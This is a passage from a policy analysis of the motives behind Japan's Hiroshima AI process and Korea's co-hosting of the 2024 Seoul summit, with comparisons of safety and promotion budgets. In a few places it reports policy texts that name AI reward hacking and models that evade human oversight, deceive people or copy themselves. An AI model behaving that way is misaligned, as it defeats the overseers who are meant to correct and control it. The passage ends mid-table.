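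The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published its official account of the summit a year later in its annual report, the Diplomatic Bluebook. The chapter, *G7 Hiroshima Summit 2023* (2024), lists the summit's outcomes under twelve lettered headings, and AI shares the eleventh with data flows. The ministry calls the Hiroshima framework a "landmark achievement" and the first in the world to set out comprehensive rules for everyone involved in AI, but it does not name any danger that the rules are meant to prevent.

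| Text | Standing | Commerce | Disinformation and copyright | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kono, April 2023 | Japan will lead; the data body is a world first | Data flows, the main subject | False information, near the end | None |
| AI Strategy Council, May 2023 | Leadership is the first basic idea | Long sections on using and developing AI | Two of the seven risks | Weapons instructions and cyberattacks, but not loss of control |
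| Kihara, June 2023 | Kishida moved first in the G7 | A worldwide race to develop and use AI | Copyright | Military use only |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024 | A "landmark" and a world first | Data flows | None | None |
| Kishida at the OECD, 2 May 2024 | Credit for launching the process | General benefits of AI | Disinformation | None |
| Kishida (2024), in *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言（ビデオメッセージ）*, 21 May 2024 | Credit for the process and the Friends Group | General benefits of AI | Disinformation | No specific harm, but support for safety testing |

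Officials claim leadership or credit in all six of these texts, mention disinformation in four and copyright in two, and come close to mentioning frontier risk in one or two. The count is crude, because data policy was Kono's job and a foreign ministry's yearbook is meant to record successes. Some of the boasting also came after the process had gone well, so it is weak evidence of why Kishida began it.

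In his opening statement at the summit's closing press conference, Prime Minister Kishida discussed nuclear disarmament, Ukraine, food, climate, health, the economy, China and North Korea, but did not mention AI (Kishida, 2023, *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio as Chair of the G7*). If Japan was using AI to raise its standing, he missed a chance to claim credit for that work before his largest audience.

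By May 2024, Prime Minister Kishida was putting more emphasis on this. Besides his pledge to lead on global rules, he promised in his keynote speech to the OECD that Japan would continue to act as a "bridge" between the organisation and Asia, as quoted in Jiji Press' *岸田首相、AIルールで国際枠組み OECD演説、東南アジア連携訴え*.

Kishida's video message to the Seoul summit is more revealing of his convictions. He said that deeper international discussion of safety was essential to get companies to follow the Hiroshima code, and he mentioned Japan's new AI safety institute. The danger he named was again disinformation. The meeting had been founded to discuss the danger of frontier models, so a prime minister who feared mass-casualty weapons or uncontrollable AI would have had a very receptive audience, and even one who only wanted to please his hosts had reason to mention them. The most likely explanation is that disinformation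 worried him most.

Kishida's Japanese wording was also firmer than the official English translation. His remarks at the OECD side event, *ＯＥＣＤ閣僚理事会サイドイベント* (Kishida, 2024), described the principles and code as duties (*sekimu*) that AI developers should observe. The English translation does not call them duties. The code was voluntary, but the firmer Japanese wording is slight evidence against the idea that he emphasized safety only for foreign audiences.

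### The Takamatsu proposal of 2016

Japan had also raised AI the last time it held the G7 presidency, in 2016. At a meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu that April, it proposed draft principles for AI research and development. The eight principles were transparency, assistance to users, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability meant that humans should be able to keep control of networks of AI systems.

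The proposal can support two accounts of 2023. In one, Japan has wanted to write the world's AI rules since long before ChatGPT. In 2017 the communications ministry's experts expanded the eight principles into a longer draft, which they labelled for international discussion. The draft appears in CSIS's timeline of Japanese AI policy (2025). In March 2023 the University of Tokyo Institute for Future Initiatives' *AI ガバナンス協調への道筋* (2023), a set of recommendations for the coming summit, credited the Takamatsu draft with starting the international discussion that led to the OECD's 2019 AI principles. The institute wanted Japan to repeat that success. One of its researchers, Arisa Ema, joined the AI Strategy Council two months later. The Takasaki declaration also records that the G7 began the discussion in 2016, so Japan had its partners' written acknowledgment of the precedent.

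The other explanation is that Japan was worried about losing control of AI systems. The 2017 draft recommended that developers consider testing systems in a closed environment before release. It also recommended that they consider having humans or other trustworthy AI systems supervise them, with the option of shutting them down or disconnecting them from networks. It discussed "reward hacking", in which a system achieves the goal it was given in a way its developers did not intend. Japanese officials wrote down these concerns years before they were fashionable among governments, which makes it hard to see whom they could have been trying to please.

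In 2016 and 2017 Japan both wanted to lead on AI rules and was concerned about controllability, but the wish to lead lasted better. In 2019 the Japanese government adopted seven Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the AI Strategy Council lists in a footnote to its paper. They cover human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. Controllability was no longer a separate principle. It was also missing from the seven risks the council listed in 2023, even though Takaichi, by then minister for science and technology policy, had attended the first meeting, according to the AI Strategy Council's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Japan's wish to lead on the rules came first among the council's basic ideas.

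The Takamatsu meeting is therefore evidence that Japan had thought about controlling AI before the British and Americans raised it, but it is weak evidence that this concern motivated Kishida in 2023.

### Where the Hiroshima code's list of dangers came from

The strongest evidence against the thesis is the code of conduct. Under its first item, developers should test advanced systems for several severe dangers, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves. If the thesis is right, a government with no interest in frontier risk presided over one of the first agreements between governments to name all of these dangers.

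Most of the list came from the United States, however. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release and to pay special attention to a list of risks. Three months later much of that list reappeared in the Hiroshima code, in nearly the same words and the same order.

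| Danger | US company commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI lowers the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons | The same, with nuclear weapons and non-state actors added |
| Cyberattacks | AI helps to find and exploit weaknesses in software | Almost the same |
| Physical effects | AI uses tools and controls physical systems | The same, with interference in critical infrastructure added |
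| Self-replication | Models copy themselves | The same, with models that train other models added |
| Harm to society | Bias and discrimination | The same, with privacy, disinformation and threats to democratic values added |
| Chain reactions | Not listed | One event harms an entire city, community or field of activity |

The dates fit this origin. At an online meeting on 7 September, chaired by Japan's communications minister Takeaki Matsumoto, G7 ministers gave transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety as examples of priority risks (Cabinet Office of Japan, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要*, 2023). That list resembles what Japanese ministers had been saying since April. The code that G7 leaders welcomed on 30 October covered weapons and self-replication. In July, the White House had said that it had consulted some twenty governments, including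 Japan's, about the company commitments and that it wanted the commitments to support Japan's G7 process.

Japan's additions are much harder to identify because the G7 did not publish who proposed which words. The additions on disinformation and privacy, and a separate item in the code on protecting personal data and intellectual property, match concerns that Japanese officials raised repeatedly, but European governments cared about all of these too. The Japanese statements of that year contain nothing similar to the additions on weapons, infrastructure or self-training models.

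Japan's clearer contribution was to get the list adopted quickly and then take it to more countries. As chair, it could have let the list be dropped or replaced with general language about safety. In an article for a Japanese government magazine, Matsuo, one of Kishida's main advisers, praised the speed of the agreement and called it "a great achievement" that the code included some specific content, such as examples of the risks developers should watch for.

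Japan gave up very little by accepting the list, though. The AI Strategy Council had noted that Japan had few developers of large generative models, the code was not binding, and the leading American companies had already promised most of the same tests. Under the standard set out earlier, an act reveals conviction only if a country seeking just status would have found it too burdensome. Agreeing to the wording does not meet that standard. The thesis allows for a conviction "borrowed from partners who cared more", which fairly describes Japan's position on weapons and self-replication in 2023. The borrowing continued in February 2024, when members of the ruling party sketched a law for advanced models. As CSIS notes, its requirements again lined up with the American commitments.

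### Hiroshima as Kishida's constituency

Domestic politics is a competing explanation for all of this. Kishida represented Hiroshima in parliament, and a Kyodo News report carried by Nordot (2024) pointed out that G7 leaders had created the AI process in his home constituency. He also needed the popularity. A Yomiuri poll during the summit put his cabinet's approval at 56%, nine points higher than a month before, and people were openly speculating that he would call an early election.

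The summit probably helped Kishida, but there is little sign that AI was the reason. He could expect voters to notice Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky's visit and the sight of American, British and French leaders laying flowers for the victims of the atomic bomb. Those were the things he talked about when the summit ended. Even Kihara's newsletter, written for voters, summed up the summit under "peace", "cooperation", "Asia" and "Hiroshima", and put ChatGPT in a separate article.

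The name "Hiroshima AI Process" is weak evidence too, because the same summit produced a Hiroshima Vision on nuclear disarmament, a Hiroshima Action Statement on food security and another Hiroshima Vision on access to medicines.

Kishida's later conduct is also hard to explain as an attempt to win votes. By December 2023 a scandal over party funds had pushed his approval to about 17% in a Jiji poll. Five months later he launched the Friends Group in Paris, which was unlikely to restore his support. Domestic advantage explains the choice of city and some of the publicity better than it explains the decision to negotiate a code.

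### The middle ground and the market

Matsuo described Japan's position as a "middle ground" between countries that promote AI and those that lean towards regulating it. He said Japan was positive about developing and using AI but was also working to make it safe, and that it should lead by balancing the international discussion. Countries seeking standing often present themselves this way.

Japan's claim to stand in the middle is doubtful, because its approach to regulation was closer to that of the United States than to Europe's. At the time of the Takasaki meeting, the Yomiuri had grouped Japan with the United States among the governments cautious about regulation, and noted that Japan had taken fewer direct steps to regulate AI than the rest of the G7. The claim makes more sense as a description of Japan's diplomacy, since it needed a text that both a heavily regulating Europe and a lightly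 regulating United States could sign.

Hiroki Habuka, a legal scholar and former official of Japan's economy ministry, co-wrote the CSIS analysis that presents the code as a tool for making national rules compatible. Most companies that develop advanced AI are from G7 countries, whose regulation ranges from the EU's binding AI Act to voluntary guidelines in Japan. If the governments all refer to the same code in their own rules, each can keep its preferred form of regulation.

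This is the interoperability that Japan had pressed for in April, and it gives the government a substantial reason for hosting apart from prestige or fear. It would also have suited a country that preferred light rules at home but wanted its companies to sell in Europe. Habuka and his co-author were less satisfied with the code than Matsuo was. They found that it closely matched policies the G7 members already had and was too vague to be useful in practice. If they are right, the code had brought Japan credit but not yet much influence.

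Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since openly combined the two purposes. On its *AI Diplomacy* page, the ministry says that AI "now directly influences national power". The page covers the Hiroshima process and other governance talks, then what the ministry calls an ecosystem of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, in which Japanese technology would help developing countries solve their social problems. Japan has AI partnerships with India, Southeast Asia and Central Asia, and a programme that brought AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to Japan in March 2026. Safety is still part of this diplomacy, as one of three pillars of an April 2026 joint statement with France.

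The page describes policy three years after Hiroshima, so it cannot prove what Kishida wanted in 2023. But the commercial hope already existed then. In the same May 2023 paper that put leadership in rule-making first, the AI Strategy Council expected AI services to help industries that had stayed within Japan expand abroad.

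## Why Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in 2024

South Korean officials were more open than Japan's about what their country would gain from hosting. On 20 May 2024, the day before the AI Seoul Summit, President Yoon's science and technology secretary, Park Sang-wook, told reporters he expected leadership in AI norms to give Korea more global influence and "lay the foundation for leapfrogging into an AI G3 country" (Daum News, *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*). "AI G3" means the world's top three AI countries, and in practice Korea was aiming for third place, behind the United States and China.

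Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, told the same briefing that hosting the summit showed that Yoon's digital initiatives and Korean companies' technical skill had "been recognized globally". After the leaders' session, the presidential office came even closer to stating a motive. It said that hosting the G7 and other leaders "reflects the country's determination to secure global leadership", according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*.

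These remarks all date from the week of the summit, more than six months after Korea had agreed to host, so they may describe benefits that officials noticed later. But officials made similar statements in November 2023. In its release on Bletchley, published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the science ministry counted Korea's role as next co-host among its main achievements there. The ministry also thought Korea's opening and closing statements to the other ministers had highlighted the country's status as a "global powerhouse" in very large AI models.

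### What Korean leaders warned about

The initiatives Wang praised began in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, when Yoon called in New York for new international norms for digital technology. He repeated the call in Paris in June 2023, and that September his government issued a Digital Bill of Rights, a charter based on five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Yoon already wanted Korea to help write digital rules, then, before most governments had thought much about frontier AI.

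Yoon spoke at Bletchley by video on 2 November 2023, promoting the charter and offering to host a forum to support a new AI organisation within the United Nations. He warned that the digital divide was worsening inequality and that fake news could threaten elections, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*. Science Minister Lee Jong-ho also called for a UN body. He wanted AI to be safe and reliable, but only "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023).

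Yoon's concerns had barely changed six months later. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) again named the digital divide and fake news, this time made with deepfakes. He said safety was needed to protect society's well-being and preserve democracy.

Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul spoke the next day at the AI Global Forum, which his ministry organised. Cho (2024) said in *Opening Remarks, AI Global Forum* that Korea produces both AI software and hardware and was therefore "well-placed to assume unique roles and responsibilities" in AI governance. He worried that differing national rules would make compliance harder for companies and leave people unsure how their rights were protected. Japan had made much the same case for interoperable rules at Takasaki, and such rules suit any country that exports technology.

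| Speaker and date | What Korea would gain or offer | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, November 2023 | A central place in talks on AI norms; low-power chips | AI's electricity use and carbon emissions |
| Yoon, 2 November 2023 | The Digital Bill of Rights; support for a UN body | Inequality and fake news |
| Park, 20 May 2024 | Influence and a path to the AI G3 | None specific |
| Wang, 20 May 2024 | Recognition of Yoon's initiatives and Korean firms | "Risks" in general |
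| Yoon, 21 May 2024 | A "responsible member of the international community" | The digital divide and deepfakes |
| Cho, 22 May 2024 | "Unique roles" in AI governance | Disinformation, digital surveillance and incompatible rules |

In the sources used here, none of these speakers mentions mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Newspapers may have left such warnings out of their reports on Bletchley and the briefing, but the foreign ministry published the full texts of Yoon's and Cho's speeches at Seoul, and these contain no such warnings either. Yoon was co-chairing a meeting in a series founded to discuss these dangers, and an international panel of scientists had published an interim report on them on 17 May, four days before he spoke. It is odd that he used his opening speech to talk about deepfakes if these dangers worried him much.

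One partial exception is a joint article by Yoon and Rishi Sunak, published in both countries on 20 May, in which they promised to ask companies to "do more to show how they assess and respond to risk". Another is in The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, which reports that a senior presidential official expected "noticeable progress" on defining AI's risks and working out how to assess them. So at least one person close to Yoon was interested in the substance of the safety talks as well as the prestige.

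### How Korea got the second summit

At Bletchley, the UK government said Korea "has agreed to co-host" the next meeting. The wording suggests that Britain asked, although Korea may have offered first.

The British government described Korea's task as taking AI safety further, while the Korean government's account gave Korea a reason to bring in new subjects. According to the British chair's statement, participants had raised "more ambitious policies around AI safety" and agreed to return to them at the Korean and French summits. The Korean science ministry reported that many countries had requested meetings with its delegation and hoped that Korea would explore additional agenda items. Both accounts may be accurate. Lee suggested low-power AI chips, which he presented as an answer to AI's growing demand for electricity.

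By spring 2024, hosting the summit seemed to offer little prestige. In late April, Coulter (2024) reported in *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout* that far fewer leaders and ministers would attend than at Bletchley. The Canadian and Dutch governments said they would not attend, though Canada's prime minister eventually joined the leaders' session and the Netherlands signed the ministers' statement.

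Korea added the AI Global Forum to this rather modest event. According to Wang, the forum grew out of proposals Yoon had made at the UN General Assembly and a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in 2023. The government was carrying out its own plan through a British summit series, and this could have increased its influence as well as its standing.

Korea deferred more to others on the guest list. China attended only the ministers' session, as it had at Bletchley. Asked why, a presidential official said the invitations had been discussed mainly among those who attended the previous year's summit, according to Asia Economy's *Presidential Office*.

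### Who widened the agenda

Wang told reporters that the British summit had focused on safety and that Seoul would add innovation and inclusivity, meaning fair access to AI's benefits. Korea probably pushed for these additions. Korea's Digital Bill of Rights already listed safety and innovation as principles, and its principles of fairness and solidarity are close to inclusivity. Korean officials had been discussing additional agenda items since the week after Bletchley. Tae Yeon Eom, writing for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, credits Korea with broadening the discussion.

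Britain accepted the broader agenda. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* describes agreement on safety, innovation and inclusivity as the "primary goal", although it also says that discussions "will focus on AI safety". Other governments and researchers were also broadening their focus. Coulter found that attention had shifted since Bletchley from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI needs. French officials told Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit. In *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024), the British think tank Chatham House welcomed the chance to go beyond a "narrow but important focus on safety". The series would probably have broadened without Korea, perhaps one meeting later.

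A government worried about frontier risk could have had a good reason to widen the agenda, because poorer countries might be more willing to discuss rules for dangerous models if the same meeting dealt with their access to useful ones. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Seoul ministers' statement.

Yoon's office justified the change differently. According to Asia Economy's *President Yoon*, it counted the broader agenda as an achievement in itself. It said this and the first agreement among leaders made the series "the only summit-level platform discussing comprehensive AI governance". Yoon also pointed out that leaders had adopted the Seoul Declaration, whereas he considered the Bletchley agreement to be at ministerial level. These claims are about the rank of a meeting that Korea had just co-chaired.

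The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, reflects Korea's commercial interest. In it, the ministers encourage companies to save resources by "applying low-power AI chips" and running environmentally friendly data centres. Lee had raised these chips at Bletchley, and Eom attributes the language on energy-efficient semiconductors to Korea. Korea has a large chip industry, and this language is its clearest contribution to the text.

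Yoon and Lee had both called for the UN organisation at Bletchley, but it appears in neither the ministers' statement nor Yoon's opening speech at Seoul. Korea may have decided that the UN's advisory body on AI, launched in October 2023, made the proposal less urgent. Still, of two specific ideas that Korea took to Britain, the one that could help sell Korean products reached the final text of the Seoul summit. This is some evidence that Korea sought commercial gain as well as standing.

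### Korea's habit of hosting

South Korea has repeatedly taken a turn at hosting a series that another country started:

| Series | First host | Korea's turn | Reasons to host besides standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summit | United States, 2010 | Second summit, March 2012 | North Korea's nuclear programme; Korean reactor exports |
| Summit for Democracy | United States, 2021 | Third summit, March 2024 | The American alliance; concern about disinformation |
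| AI summits | Britain, 2023 | Second summit, May 2024 | AI safety; chips and other AI exports |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain | Netherlands, 2023 | Second summit, September 2024 | Military use of AI on a divided peninsula |

In his speech at the AI Global Forum, Cho cited the democracy and military summits as evidence that Korea was helping to shape the rules. He described the democracy summit as an effort to counter AI-driven disinformation and surveillance, so AI was a topic at all three of Korea's 2024 meetings. There is another parallel in the 2012 nuclear summit in Seoul, where participants added the link between nuclear security and the safety of nuclear plants to an agenda that had concentrated on keeping nuclear material from terrorists. But the Fukushima accident a year earlier had given every government a reason to discuss safety, whatever the host wanted.

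Several analysts connect this kind of diplomacy with status. *South Korea's middle power diplomacy faces a harder test*, in Pearls and Irritations, says Seoul has promoted its contributions to international norms for some two decades "so as to enhance its status and influence", but calls this agenda peripheral to Korean foreign policy. RUSI's *South Korea's Global Vision* traces the wish for a larger global role through every government since the 1990s. By the early 2020s, officials described Korea as "standing shoulder-to-shoulder with the G7". Yoon made becoming a "Global Pivotal State" one of six main policy goals. Tereza Novotná notes in a paper for the Italian research institute IAI that his government presented its G7 outreach as part of the same effort.

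Korea has been willing to host prestigious summits on nuclear terrorism, democracy and military robots, so a special fear of AI isn't needed to explain why it hosted one on AI. This pattern makes standing more likely than concern about AI risk as its main motive. The pattern is much less useful for distinguishing standing from loyalty, because the United States, Britain and the Netherlands are all allies or close partners of Korea, and a government that simply agreed to its partners' requests could have the same record.

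Korea's hosting record is imperfect evidence even for weighing standing against conviction. Governments rarely publicise the invitations they decline, so the list contains only Korea's acceptances and may make it seem keener to host than it is. The nuclear summit also shows that Korea can care about the danger under discussion. Few countries had better reasons to fear nuclear weapons in 2012, even if the South Korean government also enjoyed receiving the world's leaders.

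### What the Seoul texts contain on severe risk

The best evidence that Korea co-hosted out of concern about frontier risk is the ministers' statement of 22 May. In it, the ministers recognise that a frontier model could cause severe harm by helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They also address loss of control, saying that a model might have the ability or tendency "to evade human oversight" by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human permission.

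The Hiroshima code had listed models that copy themselves as a risk, but the Seoul passage describes loss of control more fully. The ministers call for more evidence about highly autonomous models and accept "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of frontier systems. Misalignment means a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

They also planned to define thresholds, the levels at which a risk becomes severe unless developers take measures to reduce it. One method they describe is measuring what a model can do in a particular setting before safeguards are applied. They hoped to have proposals before the French summit. According to the UK government, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI.

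The Frontier AI Safety Commitments applied the same idea to companies. According to the UK government, each signatory would say when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" and how it would stay below that level. Companies would take advice on the thresholds from "home governments as appropriate", among others. The home government of Naver and Samsung Electronics was Korea's, so Korea had helped create an advisory role for itself that would require some technical expertise.

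Korea accepted that governments should "establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models available in their countries, even though its delegation at Bletchley had argued for minimal regulation. Korea was co-chairing the meeting and its own companies were involved, so a government in its position with no interest in frontier risk could have pressed for vaguer language. Its acceptance is therefore some evidence of concern about frontier risk, but how much depends partly on who wrote the text.

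### A British text on a Korean platform

No public record shows who drafted each passage. The closest is a Council of the European Union note, *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), which says the European Commission learned only "at a late stage" that the organisers wanted governments to sign documents at Seoul. On 8 May the Commission showed drafts of the leaders' declaration, the ministers' statement and the statement of intent to officials from the EU's member states. Revised versions reflecting the officials' comments followed five days later. Park said on 20 May that governments were still negotiating the wording of the summit declaration. Many people therefore contributed to these texts, and the note does not distinguish Korea's contributions from Britain's.

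The circumstances still suggest that Britain was the main source of the language on severe risk. Its own summit six months earlier had been about frontier AI, and it already had an institute testing models for these dangers, while Korea had no equivalent. *Global AI Safety Institutes* (Yoo, Noh et al., 2024), a survey by a Korean state research institute for software policy, reports that the British institute employed about 100 people by early 2024, including some 30 technical experts. In May the British institute published test results for five large language models, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, and the ability to carry out tasks without human supervision.

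The two ministers who chaired the session also emphasised different parts of the result. Britain's Michelle Donelan described Seoul as the start of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda" and talked about thresholds beyond which companies would not release their models. Lee described safety, innovation and inclusion as joint goals, promised cooperation among safety institutes, and offered to share successful examples of low-power chips. In their statement, the ministers thank the co-chairs for work on two agendas, safety and "sustainability and resilience". They don't specify which co-chair led which agenda, but the closing remarks suggest that the two divided the work.

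The two sets of company promises support the same conclusion. Britain and Korea jointly announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Seoul AI Business Pledge came from the forum that Korea ran by itself. According to Yoo and colleagues, companies pledged to take account of feedback from AI safety institutes, but also to keep investing in advanced AI, help small firms and start-ups grow, and make life easier for disadvantaged people. Their summary mentions no point at which a company would have to stop building AI.

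Korea had little to lose by accepting the ministers' language on severe risk, whoever drafted it. The statement was not binding, and refusing to discuss severe risk would have embarrassed Korea at its own summit and angered Britain, its co-host. Korea would have had reason to accept the language whether it wanted standing, good relations with Britain or less risk. Ministers from Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Chile signed the same paragraphs, and few people would infer from this that their governments were very worried about self-replicating models. Korea's role as co-chair makes its signature only slightly more informative than theirs.

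The Seoul texts are therefore fairly consistent with the thesis's second premise, that conviction was weak or borrowed. "Borrowed" may be the better word for Korea, because its government helped secure an agreement on severe risk that was more explicit than most of what its own leaders were saying.

### The promise of a safety institute

Yoon's promise of an AI safety institute is harder to explain as mere politeness, because an institute needs staff and money. He first made the promise publicly in his opening speech on 21 May, but The Asia Business Daily reported that Lee had already promised after Bletchley to study both an institute and a system for testing AI safety.

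Standing and concern about frontier risk both remain plausible motives. Yoon praised the "leading role" of Britain and the United States in founding AI safety institutes and described Korea's institute as a "node of the global network". Japan had opened one in February, and Korea would have stood out as a co-host without one. But joining a network is also a sensible way for a smaller country to study frontier models.

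At home, the government presented the institute as part of its industrial policy. On 9 April, six weeks before the summit, Yoon chaired a meeting on semiconductors at which the government presented an AI-Semiconductor Initiative. The plan set out nine technological tasks to help Korea become one of the top three AI countries, and a presidential official told Asia Economy that AI safety was a key focus of one of them. The institute would help Korea secure "safety technology". Officials were therefore treating safety as one part of winning the AI race before the summit, which supports the thesis's third premise for Korea. They kept the top-three goal afterwards, and in September 2024 Yoon launched a presidential AI committee to pursue it, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024).

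An institute founded for industrial reasons can still do serious work on frontier risk. In a paper that same month on what the Korean institute should do, Yoo and colleagues listed risks including loss of control over autonomous AI and AI help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, on the difficulty of controlling such systems. They also called safety a precondition for the AI industry's continued development and argued that rules should not shrink the industry. Korean policy researchers understood the dangers that Yoon had left out of his speech, but the paper was published four months after the summit, so it can't show why he hosted it.

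When Yoon made his promise, the government wanted to open the institute before the end of the year, but officials were still discussing where to put it and how to pay for it.

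## What the two governments spent on safety and on promotion

Founding a safety institute costs a government little compared with paying for it year after year, so Japan's and Korea's later budgets offer a check on how seriously each took the job. A supporter of the thesis could argue from those budgets as follows:

1. A government convinced that frontier risk is serious would spend a substantial sum on reducing it.
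2. Japan and Korea spent very little on safety compared with promotion.
3. The balance was already like this when they hosted.

If all three premises hold, the two governments' conviction about frontier risk was probably weak when they hosted the summits. The calculation behind the second premise depends heavily on which programmes count as safety and which count as AI.

### Japan's AI budget

Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March. Ministries submit their requests for the regular budget the previous August, and the government often adds a supplementary budget in winter. The known sums for the safety institute came through these supplementary budgets.

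| Fiscal year | All AI spending, nearly all of it promotion | Labelled as safety, trust or governance | The safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ¥113.8bn | Not found | Opened February 2024; budget not found |
| 2024 | ¥117.6bn, plus ¥165.3bn supplementary | ¥1.1bn requested; final figure not found | ¥0.38bn supplementary |
| 2025 | ¥196.9bn, plus ¥438.0bn supplementary | ¥0.9bn, plus ¥24.0bn supplementary | ¥8.8bn supplementary |
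| 2026 | ¥502.7bn | ¥1.1bn | 31 staff in April 2026; regular budget not found |
| 2027 (requests) | ¥100.9bn for one Cabinet Office programme; government total not found | Part of that programme, with no breakdown | Not found |

The regular budget totals up to 2025 come from papers for the AI Strategy Council. The 2026 figures come from the Japanese Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* ("On the AI-related budget for fiscal 2026"), and a companion sheet from the same office covers the supplementary budgets. The institute's own figures come from the Cabinet Office's plan for strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026).

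All the totals leave out programmes whose AI portion officials could not separate. The table may also understate the institute's cost, because the institute belongs to a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and that agency receives a general operating grant.

Japan's AI spending had been flat for years before the Hiroshima summit. An earlier paper for the AI Strategy Council lists ¥117.8bn in 2019 and ¥113.8bn in 2023. Parliament was considering the 2023 budget before Kishida took an interest in ChatGPT, so that budget is a fair baseline for later changes but poor evidence of his motives.

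The 2024 budget request is much better evidence. Kishida's ministries prepared it in the summer of 2023, between the Hiroshima summit and the code of conduct. They asked for ¥164.1bn for AI, 44% more than the year before. About ¥1.1bn of this came under the heading "response to risks", with roughly ¥0.3bn for contributing to international rules and most of the rest for work against false information. None of the projects under that heading would have tested models for dangerous abilities. The government sought money for the same danger Kishida named in his speeches, which is fairly strong evidence that disinformation really was his main worry.

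The education ministry asked for ¥3.0bn for research into making generative models transparent and reliable, and the budget request listed this research under AI development. Counting it as safety raises safety's share of the request from 0.6% to 2.5%.

The same programme makes later budgets hard to compare, because officials put its ¥0.8bn under research and development in 2025 and a similar sum under governance in 2026. Officially, regular spending on safety and governance therefore rose from ¥0.9bn to ¥1.1bn. With the programme included in both years, it fell from about ¥1.7bn to ¥1.1bn. Other items may have moved in the opposite direction (the 2025 safety heading included ¥150m for teaching digital literacy), so the fall may not be real. But the regular budget shows no sign of strong growth.

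The growth came in the supplementary budget for 2025, which gave ¥8.8bn to strengthening the institute. According to the Cabinet Office, the money will pay for:

- methods for checking the safety of Japanese-language output
- guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own
- research on the safety of robots that work beside people
- studies on how to test frontier models, agents and robots before release

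The last item is the closest to frontier risk, but the Cabinet Office does not give its cost separately. Its roadmap covers deepfakes and copyright infringement as well as testing whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons.

### Safety's share of Japan's spending

The simplest calculation for 2026 uses only the regular budget, in which governance receives ¥1.1bn of the ¥502.7bn for AI as a whole, or 0.2%. A supporter of the thesis could cite this figure.

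But it leaves out most of the safety money. Parliament passed the 2025 supplementary budget late in the fiscal year, and ministries are spending much of it in 2026. The finance ministry's budget examiner adds the two budgets together when describing support for AI and chips, so it is reasonable to do the same here. Safety then receives ¥25.1bn (1.1 + 24.0) of the ¥940.7bn for AI as a whole (502.7 + 438.0), or 2.7%.

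That share is too high as a measure of concern about frontier risk, because the ¥24.0bn includes work on disinformation and training for officials and engineers in Southeast Asia. Counting only the institute's ¥8.8bn lowers it to 0.9%.

METI's project to develop a general AI model for robots accounts for ¥387.3bn, or 77%, of the denominator, Japan's regular AI budget for 2026. Without it, that budget would have been ¥115.4bn, about the same as in 2023, so the apparent surge in promotion spending is largely due to this one project.

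| Safety money | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular governance money, ¥1.1bn | Regular AI budget, ¥502.7bn | 0.2% |
| All money for trust and governance, ¥25.1bn | Regular and supplementary AI budgets, ¥940.7bn | 2.7% |
| The institute alone, ¥8.8bn | The same, ¥940.7bn | 0.9% |
| The institute alone, ¥8.8bn | The same without the robot model, ¥553.4bn | 1.6% |
| The institute alone, ¥8.8bn | Support for AI and chips, about ¥1.5 trillion | 0.6% |

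The last result is a ratio, not a true share, because the institute's money may come from outside the AI and chip fund. The figures in the table differ by a factor of more than ten, although all use official numbers for roughly the same period. About 1% seems the fairest single figure for work that might bear on frontier risk, though it includes robot safety.

### Korea's 21.3 trillion won

Korea's budget follows the calendar year. The figures for promotion are enormous, but they do not form a single series.

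| Year | Money for promotion | What it covers | The safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not found | | Did not yet exist |
| 2024 | Not found | | Promised in May; budget not found |
| 2025 | About 3.3tn won, calculated from 2026 | AI projects | Not found |
| 2026 | 9.9tn won | AI projects | Not found |
| 2026, on the 2027 basis | About 10.8tn won, calculated from 2027 | Chips, physical AI and data centres | Not found |
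| 2027 (proposal) | 21.3tn won | Chips, physical AI and data centres | Not found |
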